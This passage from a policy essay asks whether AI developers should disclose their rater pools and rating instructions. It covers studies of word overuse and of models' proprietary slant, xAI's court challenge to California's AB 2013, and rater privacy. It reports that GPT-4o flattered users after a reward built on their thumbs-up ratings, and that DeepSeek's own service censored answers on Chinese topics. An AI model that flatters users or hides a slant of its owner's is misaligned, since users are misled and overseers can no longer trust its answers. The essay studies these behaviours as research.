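The same arithmetic makes it hard to work backwards from the model to the ratings. A factor of about 120 could also come from a score gap of 0.48 with β at 0.1, which means 62% of judgements favoured the word. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell a slight preference that training amplified a lot from a much stronger one that it amplified less.

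The experiment also can't explain why raters would prefer such words. Juzek and Ward name age, location, dialect and the task itself as possible reasons. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so models may have sped up an ordinary change between generations. Tired raters skimming unfamiliar text may also treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward couldn't test the dialect theory because they had no comparison group from somewhere like Britain or the United States.

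The researchers also left out "delve", which had become notorious by then. In their earlier study, 201 participants in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words. The overall result was inconclusive, but participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they recognised it as a ChatGPT word. OpenAI's raters in 2022 could not have had that reaction, so researchers can't recreate their judgements by asking people now. The best surviving evidence is whatever records OpenAI kept.

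A developer could probably answer much of the question from those records with little extra work. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether two groups of raters differed by 2.4 percentage points in how often they chose answers with a given word. It would need about 6,800 independent judgements from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level (2 × 0.25 × 2.8²/0.024²). It might need four times as many if individual raters varied as much as Juzek and Ward's participants did. A developer with tens of thousands of judgements might already have enough, if the word appeared in enough of the answers.

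A list of the raters' countries would help much less. It could rule out the Nigerian explanation if it included no Nigerians, but finding many wouldn't confirm it. Ugwuanyi cites a 2022 study in which data workers from six countries, including Nigeria, felt that strict quality rules based on Western norms pushed out their own English. If ChatGPT's raters worked under similar rules, their instructions may have affected their ratings more than their dialect did.

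### Comparing models with one another

Political slant is harder to measure than vocabulary because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* by comparing a model with its competitors. They look for "proprietary alignment", behaviour that a company builds into its model to suit its own aims. Their method needs only black-box access.

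An auditor first picks a model and a subject on which it might be slanted. Arbabi and Kerschbaum had GPT-4o write questions on the subject, asked eight models those questions, and measured in two ways how unusual each model's answers were.

One measure uses software to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Answers with similar content have embeddings that are close together. A model's deviation on a question is the average distance between its answer's embedding and those of the other seven answers. Its overall deviation is the average across all questions.

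For the other, a judge model marks every answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. For each question, the auditor subtracts the other models' median mark from the mark of the model being tested. If the model gets 7 and the others get 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, its deviation is 6. Its overall deviation is the median of its deviations across the questions.

The table gives the main results. Its last column shows how much more the model deviated overall than the others did, on a ten-point scale, according to two judges.

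| Subject | Model and host | Distance from other models | Typical distance among the others | Extra deviation (GPT-5.2 / Gemini judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (100 questions) | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's own service | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 6 / 7 |
| China (100 questions) | DeepSeek-R1, hosted by Amazon | 0.0286 | 0.0318 | −0.5 / 0 |
| US politics (100 questions) | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's own service | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0 / 0 |
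| Meta (50 questions) | Meta AI chatbot, based on Llama 4 | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 2.75 / 2.5 |
| Meta (50 questions) | Llama 4 Maverick, hosted by Amazon | 0.0303 | 0.0344 | 0 / 0 |

DeepSeek's own service stood out on sensitive Chinese topics but not on American ones, and Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta. Both findings are statistically significant on both measures. News outlets had already reported this behaviour, but mostly from a few examples, so these findings are much better evidence that it is systematic.

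Amazon hosted what was nominally the same DeepSeek model, and its answers about China were unremarkable. If the two copies were identical, the difference between Amazon's answers and those from DeepSeek's own service must come from something DeepSeek added to that service, such as a filter or a system prompt, and not from its raters. Outsiders could narrow the cause this far without any disclosure about raters, but they needed a second copy of the model that ran without the developer's additions. Developers that keep their weights private need not offer such a copy.

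In most cases the method shows only that a difference exists. Arbabi and Kerschbaum count anything a company does in training, fine-tuning or deployment as a possible source of proprietary alignment, and their scores don't separate these stages. If the Amazon copy had been just as evasive about China, the cause could have been the text DeepSeek trained on, its raters, their instructions or a list of topics to refuse.

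Researchers tested the method's sensitivity by deliberately giving a model a slant. They trained a small Llama model on answers to sensitive questions about China, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers coming from DeepSeek's service and the rest from Claude. The larger DeepSeek's share, the more the trained model deviated from comparable models, and the difference was detectable after a single pass through the data. The researchers knew the cause because they had created it, but an auditor who received only the finished model would have had to guess.

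The comparison can also produce false alarms. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum treated each of the eight models in turn as the suspect, the embedding measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot on US politics. The judges did not confirm either result, which suggests that the two models differed only in writing style. An auditor should therefore take a finding seriously only if the embedding measure and the judges agree.

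But the judge's score can miss a narrow slant because it is a median. A model that gave heavily censored answers to 40 of 100 questions and ordinary answers to the rest would have a median deviation of zero. The embedding measure would probably detect the 40 censored answers, but an auditor who required confirmation from the judge's score would dismiss the finding.

A more serious problem for the attribution argument is that the method can't detect values that all the models share. If every developer hired raters from the same few vendors and their models all acquired the same lean, none of them would stand out, and an even-handed model would look like the outlier. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that their results depend on the comparison group, which consisted mostly of Western models, and that a group of Eastern models might have given different results. The method would probably also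 miss the overuse of "delve", since Juzek and Ward's impression is that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words.

An auditor also has to suspect a slant on a particular subject before starting, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum designed the method to confirm such suspicions. They leave finding unsuspected slants to future work.

### What OpenAI revealed about GPT-4o

Sometimes a developer does explain a change in its model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. They could notice the flattery without any disclosure, but its cause was much less obvious, since a new system prompt, different raters or new rating instructions could each have produced it.

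OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

ChatGPT's users were rating answers to their own prompts and may have favoured those that agreed with them, which would explain the model's flattery. A disclosure duty limited to paid raters would not have covered these ratings.

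Even so, OpenAI didn't blame the thumbs-up reward alone. The update also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" in combination. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reported less cautiously that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term user feedback. Outsiders would need to see versions of the model trained with and without each change to know which account is closer to the truth.

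The weight given to the new reward would matter as much as its existence. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs-up reward counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher overall (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2). At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5). In both cases the developer could truthfully disclose that it trains on users' ratings, and readers couldn't tell from that which answer the training favors.

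The episode also shows the value of knowing what evaluators were told. According to the same news summary, OpenAI's testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of flattery. Some felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after good results in a user trial. Someone who knew only that human testers had approved the update would have trusted it too much.

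OpenAI explained itself after a public outcry over behaviour that anyone could see. A subtle political lean might never cause such an outcry, which would leave the company under much less pressure to explain it. The case shows how useful a developer's account can be, but OpenAI was the only source for its explanation, so the case doesn't show how to check such an account.

### Values that don't come from the raters

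Even with complete and accurate information about raters, outsiders would sometimes misidentify the source of a model's values, because a model can acquire values before any rater sees its answers. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the available Chinese training text, which the Chinese government heavily influences through censorship and its own publications. The developers may never have intended the behaviour. A critic who saw it and then read that the company employed raters in China might well blame the raters.

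Values can also pass from one model to another. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's small Llama model became evasive about China because it learned from DeepSeek's answers, even though no one rated its own answers. A company that trains on model-written data could describe every rater it hired and still leave out the source of a habit its model inherited. To find that source, a reader would need to know which models wrote the data, and perhaps how their developers trained them.

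Several parts of a model's training often encourage the same behavior. Ugwuanyi describes a 2024 study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English. The models' responses to non-standard varieties contained 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning content and 9% more comprehension failures than their responses to Standard American English. Ugwuanyi blames training data dominated by British and American English and rating instructions that reward "correct" English. Both explanations are plausible, but the test results can't show how much each contributed.

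If most of the bias comes from the training text, hiring raters who speak other varieties of English may do little to reduce it. If most of it comes from the instructions, rewriting them could help quickly.

### The experiments that would separate the causes

Juzek and Ward measured what people preferred but did not train a model on those preferences. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained models but varied which model's answers went into the training data, not who judged the answers. Neither experiment shows how a model would change if a developer replaced its raters or rewrote their instructions.

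Juzek and Ward cite a 2024 study of formatting habits, such as using bold type and emoji, which found that subtle differences in the preferences used for training can substantially change a model's behaviour. This supports the claim that preference data matter, but it doesn't show how much of a model's political or moral lean comes from the raters' backgrounds and how much from their instructions.

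To test directly whether the raters or their instructions affect a model's values more, researchers could ask two groups of raters, perhaps from different countries, to judge the same set of answers from one model to one set of prompts. Half of each group would follow one set of instructions and half would follow another. The researchers would then train four copies of the model, one on each set of judgements. If the copies differed mainly by rater group, the makeup of the pool would be the more important fact to disclose. If they differed mainly by instructions, a description of the pool would reveal little unless the instructions were disclosed too.

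University researchers could run a small version of this test on an open model. The Community Alignment dataset could supply judgements for the comparison between countries, but the researchers would have to collect new ones to test a second set of instructions. The results might not carry over to a frontier model, whose developer combines human judgements with AI feedback, written principles and other kinds of training. To measure the raters' influence on such a model, someone would have to retrain it with different judgements and keep everything else the same. If the weights and training data are private, only the developer can do that or enable someone else to do it.

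## Do competition and vendor contracts justify secrecy?

If a developer keeps its preference data private, some questions about its model's values will go unanswered. The reason developers give most openly for this secrecy is competition, which OpenAI cited for GPT-4. The strength of that reason depends on what a rival could do with each disclosed fact.

### How disclosure could help a rival

The competitive argument has four steps:

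1. It takes money and time to learn which instructions and which raters produce useful judgements.
2. A developer that has learned this can write much of it down, and a rival could copy the document for almost nothing.
3. The knowledge is worth less to the developer once its rivals have it too.
4. A developer that expects to lose its advantage will spend less on gaining it, and models will improve more slowly.

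Lambert's account of the calibration batches that open a data contract suggests that disclosing instructions would save rivals some money. A developer is partly paying for those batches to find out what is wrong with its instructions, and a rival could start from the corrected version. The rival would still have some of that expense, because its model would make different mistakes, which the copied instructions may not cover.

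The last step is that immediate disclosure can remove a developer's incentive to improve its instructions. Suppose an improvement costs $5 million to develop. Over the next year it would bring in $8 million if no rival had it, but only $3 million if every rival did. If the developer keeps the instructions secret, it makes a profit of $3 million. If it must publish them at once, it loses $2 million, so it won't do the work. If it can wait six months, it brings in $4 million in the first half of the year and $1.5 million in the second, for a profit of $0.5 million.

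If the shared improvement still brought in $6 million, immediate publication would cut the profit to $1 million but leave the work worth doing. Only developers know their own figures, so the size of the harm is hard to debate. But the example shows that the timing of disclosure matters as well as its content.

If every frontier developer had to publish its instructions, each could also read the others'. The company with the best instructions would probably still lose more than it gained, and a company outside the law's reach could read everyone else's without publishing its own.

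xAI has made the most detailed public version of the competitive argument, though about training data in general. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its request that a federal court block California's AB 2013, gives the example of legal data. Many developers might collect court records from the courts' own websites, while a few also use less obvious sources and so train a better legal model. If rivals learned what those sources were, they would go and get the same data. The size of a dataset would show them what they lacked, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI thought most useful.

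This reasoning applies only partly to preference data. A rival that learns the name of a website can often copy its contents, but one that learns a developer's raters live in Kenya and India still has to pay for its own judgements. The instructions given to raters are the main thing a rival could copy and use directly.

### Which facts are worth most to a rival

The table ranks the facts that a disclosure duty might cover by what a competitor could do with each one. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement.

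| Fact | What a rival could do with it | Likely value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full rating instructions, with corner cases and examples | Give them to its own raters | High |
| Task designs (the prompts and problems set for raters) | Reuse them, and infer which skills the developer plans to improve | High |
| Quality checks and rules for discarding judgements | Copy the checks, then adjust them to its own tasks | Moderate |
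| Pay rates | Outbid the developer for scarce experts | Moderate for specialists, otherwise low |
| Vendors' names | Approach the same vendor, if it isn't already a customer | Low |
| Makeup of the rater pool | Recruit similar people, without knowing whether that helped | Low |
| Rates of agreement between raters | Compare them with its own | Low |

The competitive argument is weak against requiring developers to describe their rater pool or report how often raters agreed. It is strongest against requiring them to publish their full instructions to raters, but readers most need those instructions to learn whether a developer asked raters to favor a particular slant.

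The conflict is smaller than it looks, because some instructions are more valuable than others. A long guide to judging computer code or tax advice may contain a good deal of hard-won expertise. A page on judging answers about abortion probably contains less that a rival would pay for, and it is the one that matters for the attribution argument. A duty to disclose only instructions on political and moral questions, tone and refusals would leave most of the expert guides secret. It would be harder to draft, though, because instructions on medical answers, for example, may mix expertise with a choice about how cautious the model should be, and a developer would have a reason to classify them as expertise.

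Secrecy also protects a company less when rivals can copy its chatbot's behaviour directly. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's small Llama model picked up DeepSeek's evasiveness about China by training on DeepSeek's answers alone. A company that admired another chatbot's manner could train on its answers without knowing what the raters had read, although terms of service may forbid this.

Some organisations have published rating instructions or preference data without apparent serious harm to their business. OpenAI released InstructGPT's rating instructions in 2022, and ChatGPT still became the best-known chatbot after its launch later that year. The market had far fewer competitors then, so this is weak evidence about how publication would affect a developer now. In 2025 NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of more than 40,000 human preference judgements, under a licence that allows commercial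 use. This shows that a large company can release judgements without unacceptable harm to itself. But NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips and benefits when other companies train models, so its example doesn't show that a company selling access to a flagship model could do the same.

### The Mercor breach

A data breach tested the competitive argument for secrecy in spring 2026, when hackers broke into Mercor. The company recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce training data, including data for reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its clients. Investors had valued the two-year-old company at $10 billion the previous October.

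The attackers reached Mercor through its use of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A group known as TeamPCP had obtained a maintainer's credentials and, on 27 March, used them to publish two malicious versions of the library, which stole passwords and access keys from computers that ran them. The versions were online for about 40 minutes. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, then claimed responsibility for the Mercor breach and began auctioning the data.

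According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the thieves took about four terabytes:

- 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform
- a 211-gigabyte database of users
- roughly three terabytes of recorded video interviews and identity documents

The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. One of them filed a class action on 1 April, alleging that Mercor failed to protect its systems.

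These three categories account for roughly all of the stolen data, and none of them consists of clients' rating instructions. The instructions could still have been stolen, because hundreds of pages can fit into a few megabytes. Lapsus$ also posted samples that referred to data from Slack, a workplace messaging service, and from a ticketing system, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Staff may well have discussed clients' projects in both.

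Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, describes fears that the breach had exposed several AI companies' data selection methods, labelling protocols and training plans. Mint reports that Mercor's spokesperson did not tell reporters whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data.

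Meta's decision suggests that labelling protocols have commercial value, since a company doesn't lightly stop using a supplier it needs. But Meta gave no public reason, and it may have worried more about sending new material to a vendor that criminals had just hacked, or about being drawn into the lawsuits over personal data. OpenAI presumably had similar secrets at risk and kept using the vendor.

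The accounts of the breach date from its first days and describe what companies feared, so they are too early to establish whether a rival gained anything. A gain would also be hard to prove. A judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had benefited from trade secrets taken by former xAI employees, because xAI had not connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the court never reached the harder question of how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used the secrets. A developer trying to prove that a rival used its rating instructions would face the same difficulty as outsiders who try to trace a model's values. It might recognise its own model's habits in the rival's model, but it could not be sure how they got there.

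Even good evidence that the breach did no harm would not show what effect a disclosure duty would have. A reputable developer that bought stolen instructions would risk lawsuits and possibly prosecution, and its staff might report it. If the law required developers to publish their instructions, the same developer could download them legally and give them to its raters immediately.

Vendors have also exposed documents through carelessness. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential. A rival that obtained a link could have read them, while the public didn't know they existed. Secrecy that depends on vendors may therefore keep instructions from the public more reliably than from competitors.

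### What vendor contracts can and can't justify

Confidentiality agreements for preference data collection can bind the developer, the vendor and the raters. The vendor promises not to reveal the developer's instructions or use them for other customers. In return, the developer may promise not to reveal the vendor's prices or recruiting methods. The vendor then has its raters promise not to discuss the work, which protects both companies.

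Disclosure could also hurt vendors. If a vendor has found a good way to recruit and test Portuguese-speaking doctors, that method is part of what it sells, and requiring the developer to disclose it could reveal it to other vendors. Legislators could avoid most of this harm by requiring developers to disclose who the raters were and what instructions they received, but not how the vendor found them.

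Confidentiality is less complete than the contracts suggest, because one vendor often serves several rivals, as Mercor does. Even if a contract forbids the vendor to pass one client's documents to another, its project managers still remember which instructions worked, and its raters may judge answers for one company and later for a competitor. Nobody outside the trade knows how much know-how spreads this way. To the extent that it does, publication would reveal less to competitors, and Bommasani and colleagues' point about facts that rivals already know would apply.

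A private confidentiality contract is not by itself a reason to reject a disclosure law. If it were, any two companies could escape such a law by agreeing to keep the information secret as soon as a bill appeared. The contract is evidence that someone thought the information worth protecting, but a legislature has to weigh that interest directly, and the contractual obligation doesn't make it any stronger.

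A developer whose existing contracts require secrecy might have to break either those contracts or a disclosure law. Commercial confidentiality agreements commonly allow a party to disclose what a law or court order requires, usually after warning the other side. AI developers and their vendors seldom publish their contracts, so outsiders can't check whether they contain such a clause, but it would be surprising if companies with large legal departments had left it out. A law could also give developers and vendors a few months to renegotiate, or apply only to data collected under new contracts.

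In the United States, a company might use the Constitution's Contracts Clause to challenge a state law that interfered with its existing agreements. Courts allow states to interfere reasonably with contracts for a legitimate public purpose, and the clause does not protect contracts signed after the law takes effect. xAI challenged AB 2013 on three other constitutional grounds but not this one.

### Trade secrets and the Monsanto case

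American law treats a trade secret as a kind of property. Under both California and federal law, it is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Rating instructions could qualify even if thousands of raters had read them, as long as each had promised confidentiality. Leaving them in a publicly readable document would weaken the claim. xAI told the court about precautions such as confidentiality agreements for employees and access that expires when a project ends. Those precautions cover its own staff and systems, so for rating instructions a judge would also consider what the vendor did to keep them secret.

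The U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides, and it challenged a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use them when considering competitors' products.

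The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so breaking it could amount to a taking. After 1978, the law explicitly allowed disclosure of health and safety data. A company that then submitted data in exchange for permission to sell its product knew the terms, so disclosure under those terms was not a taking. Monsanto also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because the law had not promised confidentiality then.

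The case favours a disclosure duty that covers only preference data collected after the law passes. A developer that wrote its instructions in 2024 could say that it spent the money expecting secrecy, but it couldn't easily say that about instructions written after the law passed. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that AB 2013 is more exposed to this argument because it covers models released before the legislature enacted it. A duty for preference data could avoid the problem by exempting earlier data, and would lose little by doing so, since developers collect new judgements for each generation of models.

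xAI relies on a precedent less favorable to advocates of disclosure, the 2002 decision *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand. According to one of the opinions, a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it completely destroys valuable trade secrets. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, but an opponent of publishing full rating instructions would surely cite it, because such instructions are closer to a recipe than anything AB 2013 requires developers to disclose.

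### What the court decided in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure the next day. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcement, but found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

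In its property claim, xAI first argued that forced disclosure appropriated its trade secrets outright, because the right to exclude others is the whole point of a secret. Hattingh knows of no trade secret case in which anyone has won with that argument. xAI argued in the alternative that the law regulated its property so heavily that it amounted to a taking. To decide this second argument, courts weigh the economic damage, the purpose and nature of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested.

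Bernal did not need to weigh those factors in detail, because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He did accept that datasets could be trade secrets. Courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so xAI may yet make a better case without making its secrets public.

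xAI came closest to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and the outcome often depends on how demanding a test the court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
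- Under the test from a case called *Zauderer*, the state has much more freedom to require purely factual and uncontroversial information.

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information they could use to choose an AI model. xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs and could learn nothing useful from facts about its training data. Bernal found this hard to believe, according to PPC Land, but he also thought the record was too limited to determine whether California had required more disclosure than it needed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but that was not enough for an injunction.

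xAI also called the law too vague to obey. The statute defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. The judge observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and he found this claim premature too.

No court has decided whether any particular fact about xAI's data is a trade secret, or whether AB 2013 goes further than the Constitution allows. But the ruling does suggest that a developer can't defeat a disclosure law merely by saying that its industry is competitive. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their statements without suing, as Sokhansanj notes, and this also counts against xAI. However, those statements reveal very little, so they show only that a developer can publish a vague summary without giving up much.

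xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California told the court that xAI hadn't named a specific secret that the law would make it publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remained in force, and Bernal had paused the rest of the case until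 the appeal is over.

The appeals court could rule only on the injunction, or it could say more about which free-speech test applies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Any US requirement to disclose how developers collect preference data would face the same risk.

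### How a rule on rating instructions might fare

A rule requiring developers to publish their rating instructions would be easier to defend against a charge of vagueness than AB 2013. If the rule covered "the text that raters received, in each version," there would be little doubt about what to publish. Drafters would still have to specify whether it covers a vendor's additions or advice given in a chat room, but they can do that in a sentence or two.

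Requiring such precise disclosure would also strengthen a developer's property claim. Hattingh explains that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific working details, such as a recipe or manufacturing instructions, than for general descriptions. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing its method, but publishing its complete instructions would reveal any clever techniques they contain. xAI lost partly because it made only general claims, whereas a developer challenging this rule could show the judge the instructions and the invoices for the batches used to improve them.

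A legislator could reduce that risk by letting developers redact trade secrets, as California's SB 53 does for safety disclosures. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve but accepts that they may undercut transparency. For example, a developer could redact the one sentence in its rating instructions that skewed the result. A narrower exemption might cover technical guidance on code, mathematics and professional work but not instructions about contested moral or political questions.

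The free-speech claim could be harder to defeat because of why people want such a rule. xAI argued that California really aimed to influence what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal rejected this, PPC Land reports, partly because the language about bias came from a labour federation's advocacy and not from the statute or a legislator. Sponsors of a rule on rating instructions might well say they wanted to know whose politics a model had learned. A developer could quote them to argue that the state was trying to change its opinions.

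A developer challenging a California disclosure requirement could cite a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that applied strict scrutiny to a state law making social media companies report on their content-moderation policies. Instructions on how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion or immigration look more like a moderation policy than like the size of a dataset. California could reply that it was asking only for the text of a document, which is a plain fact about how the company made its product, but courts might still hesitate to call the subject uncontroversial.

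A disclosure duty would be easier to defend legally if it depended on what developers claim. A law could apply only to companies that advertise their models as reflecting the public's preferences, and require them to state how they chose and instructed the raters behind that claim. Its purpose would be to keep customers from being misled, which is the traditional reason for allowing compelled commercial disclosure. Sokhansanj describes xAI as urging courts to confine the lenient *Zauderer* test to roughly that purpose, so such a duty might survive even if xAI won on this point. It would also address the mismatch between claims and practice that worries Coyne. But a developer could avoid the duty by making no such claim, and the public would then learn nothing about its raters.

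These constitutional limits apply only in the United States. The EU could add rating instructions to the summaries it already requires, subject to its own protections for trade secrets. If the EU made the instructions public, anyone in California could read them too, and American courts could no longer protect them as trade secrets.

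## Would disclosure expose raters to identification or manipulation?

Some objections to disclosure concern the raters and don't depend on worries about competition. A reader might identify a rater and learn what she earns or how she judges answers about abortion. Someone who wants to change a model's answers might use the published facts to bribe raters or get hired as a rater. Both risks depend heavily on which facts a developer publishes and how many raters it has.

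### How a table of traits can identify a person

A developer with 40 raters, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, might publish a table that sorts them by two genders, five age bands, ten countries and three levels of education. The table would have 300 cells (2 × 5 × 10 × 3). If raters fell into the cells at random, about 35 of the 40 would be alone in theirs (40 × (299/300)³⁹). With 30,000 raters, the same table would average 100 people per cell.

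That average is less reassuring than it looks, because raters are not spread evenly. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 live in a certain country, 2% are over 65, half are women and a third have a postgraduate degree. If these traits are unrelated, the table will contain about one woman over 65 who lives in that country and has a postgraduate degree (30,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.33).

Some traits also narrow the search much more than others. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that removes identifying details from text, gives several examples. An exact date of birth is far more revealing than a gender, and living in Rhode Island is more revealing than living in California. A 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. A rule that limited only the number of published traits would therefore miss much of the risk.

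If a cell in the table contains only one rater, such as a Kenyan woman aged 45 to 54 with a degree, a reader still has to know or guess who she is. A former colleague might, but would learn almost nothing new about her if the table contains only counts. The harm comes when the table also gives another fact about that cell, such as hourly pay or the share of judgements that the developer threw away. The colleague could then learn that the developer had rejected most of her work.

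The judgements can identify people too. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges researchers to publish each rater's judgements separately, preferably in anonymous form, because merging them can unfairly disregard some raters and sometimes whole social groups. Studying individual raters requires a code that links each rater's judgements. Twenty choices between two answers can form about a million patterns (2²⁰), so someone who knew how a friend had made those 20 choices could often find her code in a pool of several thousand and then see all her other judgements. Where raters mostly agree, many of them will share a pattern. They disagree more on religion or politics, so the judgements people would most want to keep private also identify them best.

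### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use coarser categories. With two genders, two age bands and three regions, the 40 raters would fall into only 12 cells. Some raters would still be alone in their cell, but fewer than before. Coarser categories would also remove detail that researchers may need. If the table put Kenyans and Nigerians together under "Africa", nobody could use it to test whether Nigerian raters taught ChatGPT to say "delve".

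A developer could also publish a separate total for each trait. Casper and colleagues report that Anthropic did something similar in 2022, reporting that 82% of its initial pool of evaluators was white, compared with 68% of those it hired. Readers can learn something about selection from these percentages without learning about any individual. But they can't learn from separate totals how traits combine, such as whether all the older raters lived in one country. Separate totals also don't protect a rater who is the only one with a trait, such as the only rater from Iceland.

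Another option is a minimum cell size. The developer might publish a cell only if it holds at least ten people, and merge or hide the rest. A table of 40 raters could then show at most four cells. The developer would also have to be careful with totals. If a reader knows there are 40 raters and the visible cells add up to 37, they can work out that the hidden cell holds three. A stricter version, called k-anonymity, allows a record into a published dataset only if at least k − 1 other records have the same identifying traits.

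Such rules can remove most of a dataset. In its ruling on remedies for Google's unlawful search monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) discussed testimony about data that Google shares with competitors under EU law. Google's privacy filters had excluded 99% of the queries. Search queries are an extreme case because so many are rare or unique. A table of raters would lose a much smaller share, but the smallest groups would disappear first.

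Small groups of raters can matter a great deal. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how researchers collect human judgements, asks dataset developers to consider which communities a model will affect most and whether the raters include members of those communities. It also warns that publishing raters' social traits can inadvertently make them identifiable. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, who argue for more varied groups of raters in RLHF, think that marginalised people can be especially good at spotting assumptions that others overlook. A developer that followed this advice and hired six raters from a small minority might have to leave that group out of its published table to avoid identifying them.

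Hiring more raters is one way to reduce privacy risks, according to *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which modelled the judgements of 5,002 individual raters. Earlier work had modelled pools of 18 and 82. A larger pool would improve privacy only if researchers also combined the individual results effectively. It may not be possible to hire thousands of raters for specialist work.

Researchers can sometimes replace a long list of demographic questions, which might include sexual orientation, with less intrusive ones. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that survey answers about raters' online preferences were extremely useful for predicting how they would rate content. The method also did not need a code linking each judgement to a particular rater. This helps with predicting disagreement, but checking whether the pool resembles the public still requires at least some demographic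 facts.

For some models, demographic facts about raters may not be worth collecting. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* concludes that knowing more about raters is not always relevant and might violate their privacy. Some developers hire raters only to apply the developer's own standards, a role Coyne calls extension. In that case, a law requiring data on the raters' nationality and education would create a privacy risk for a small benefit.

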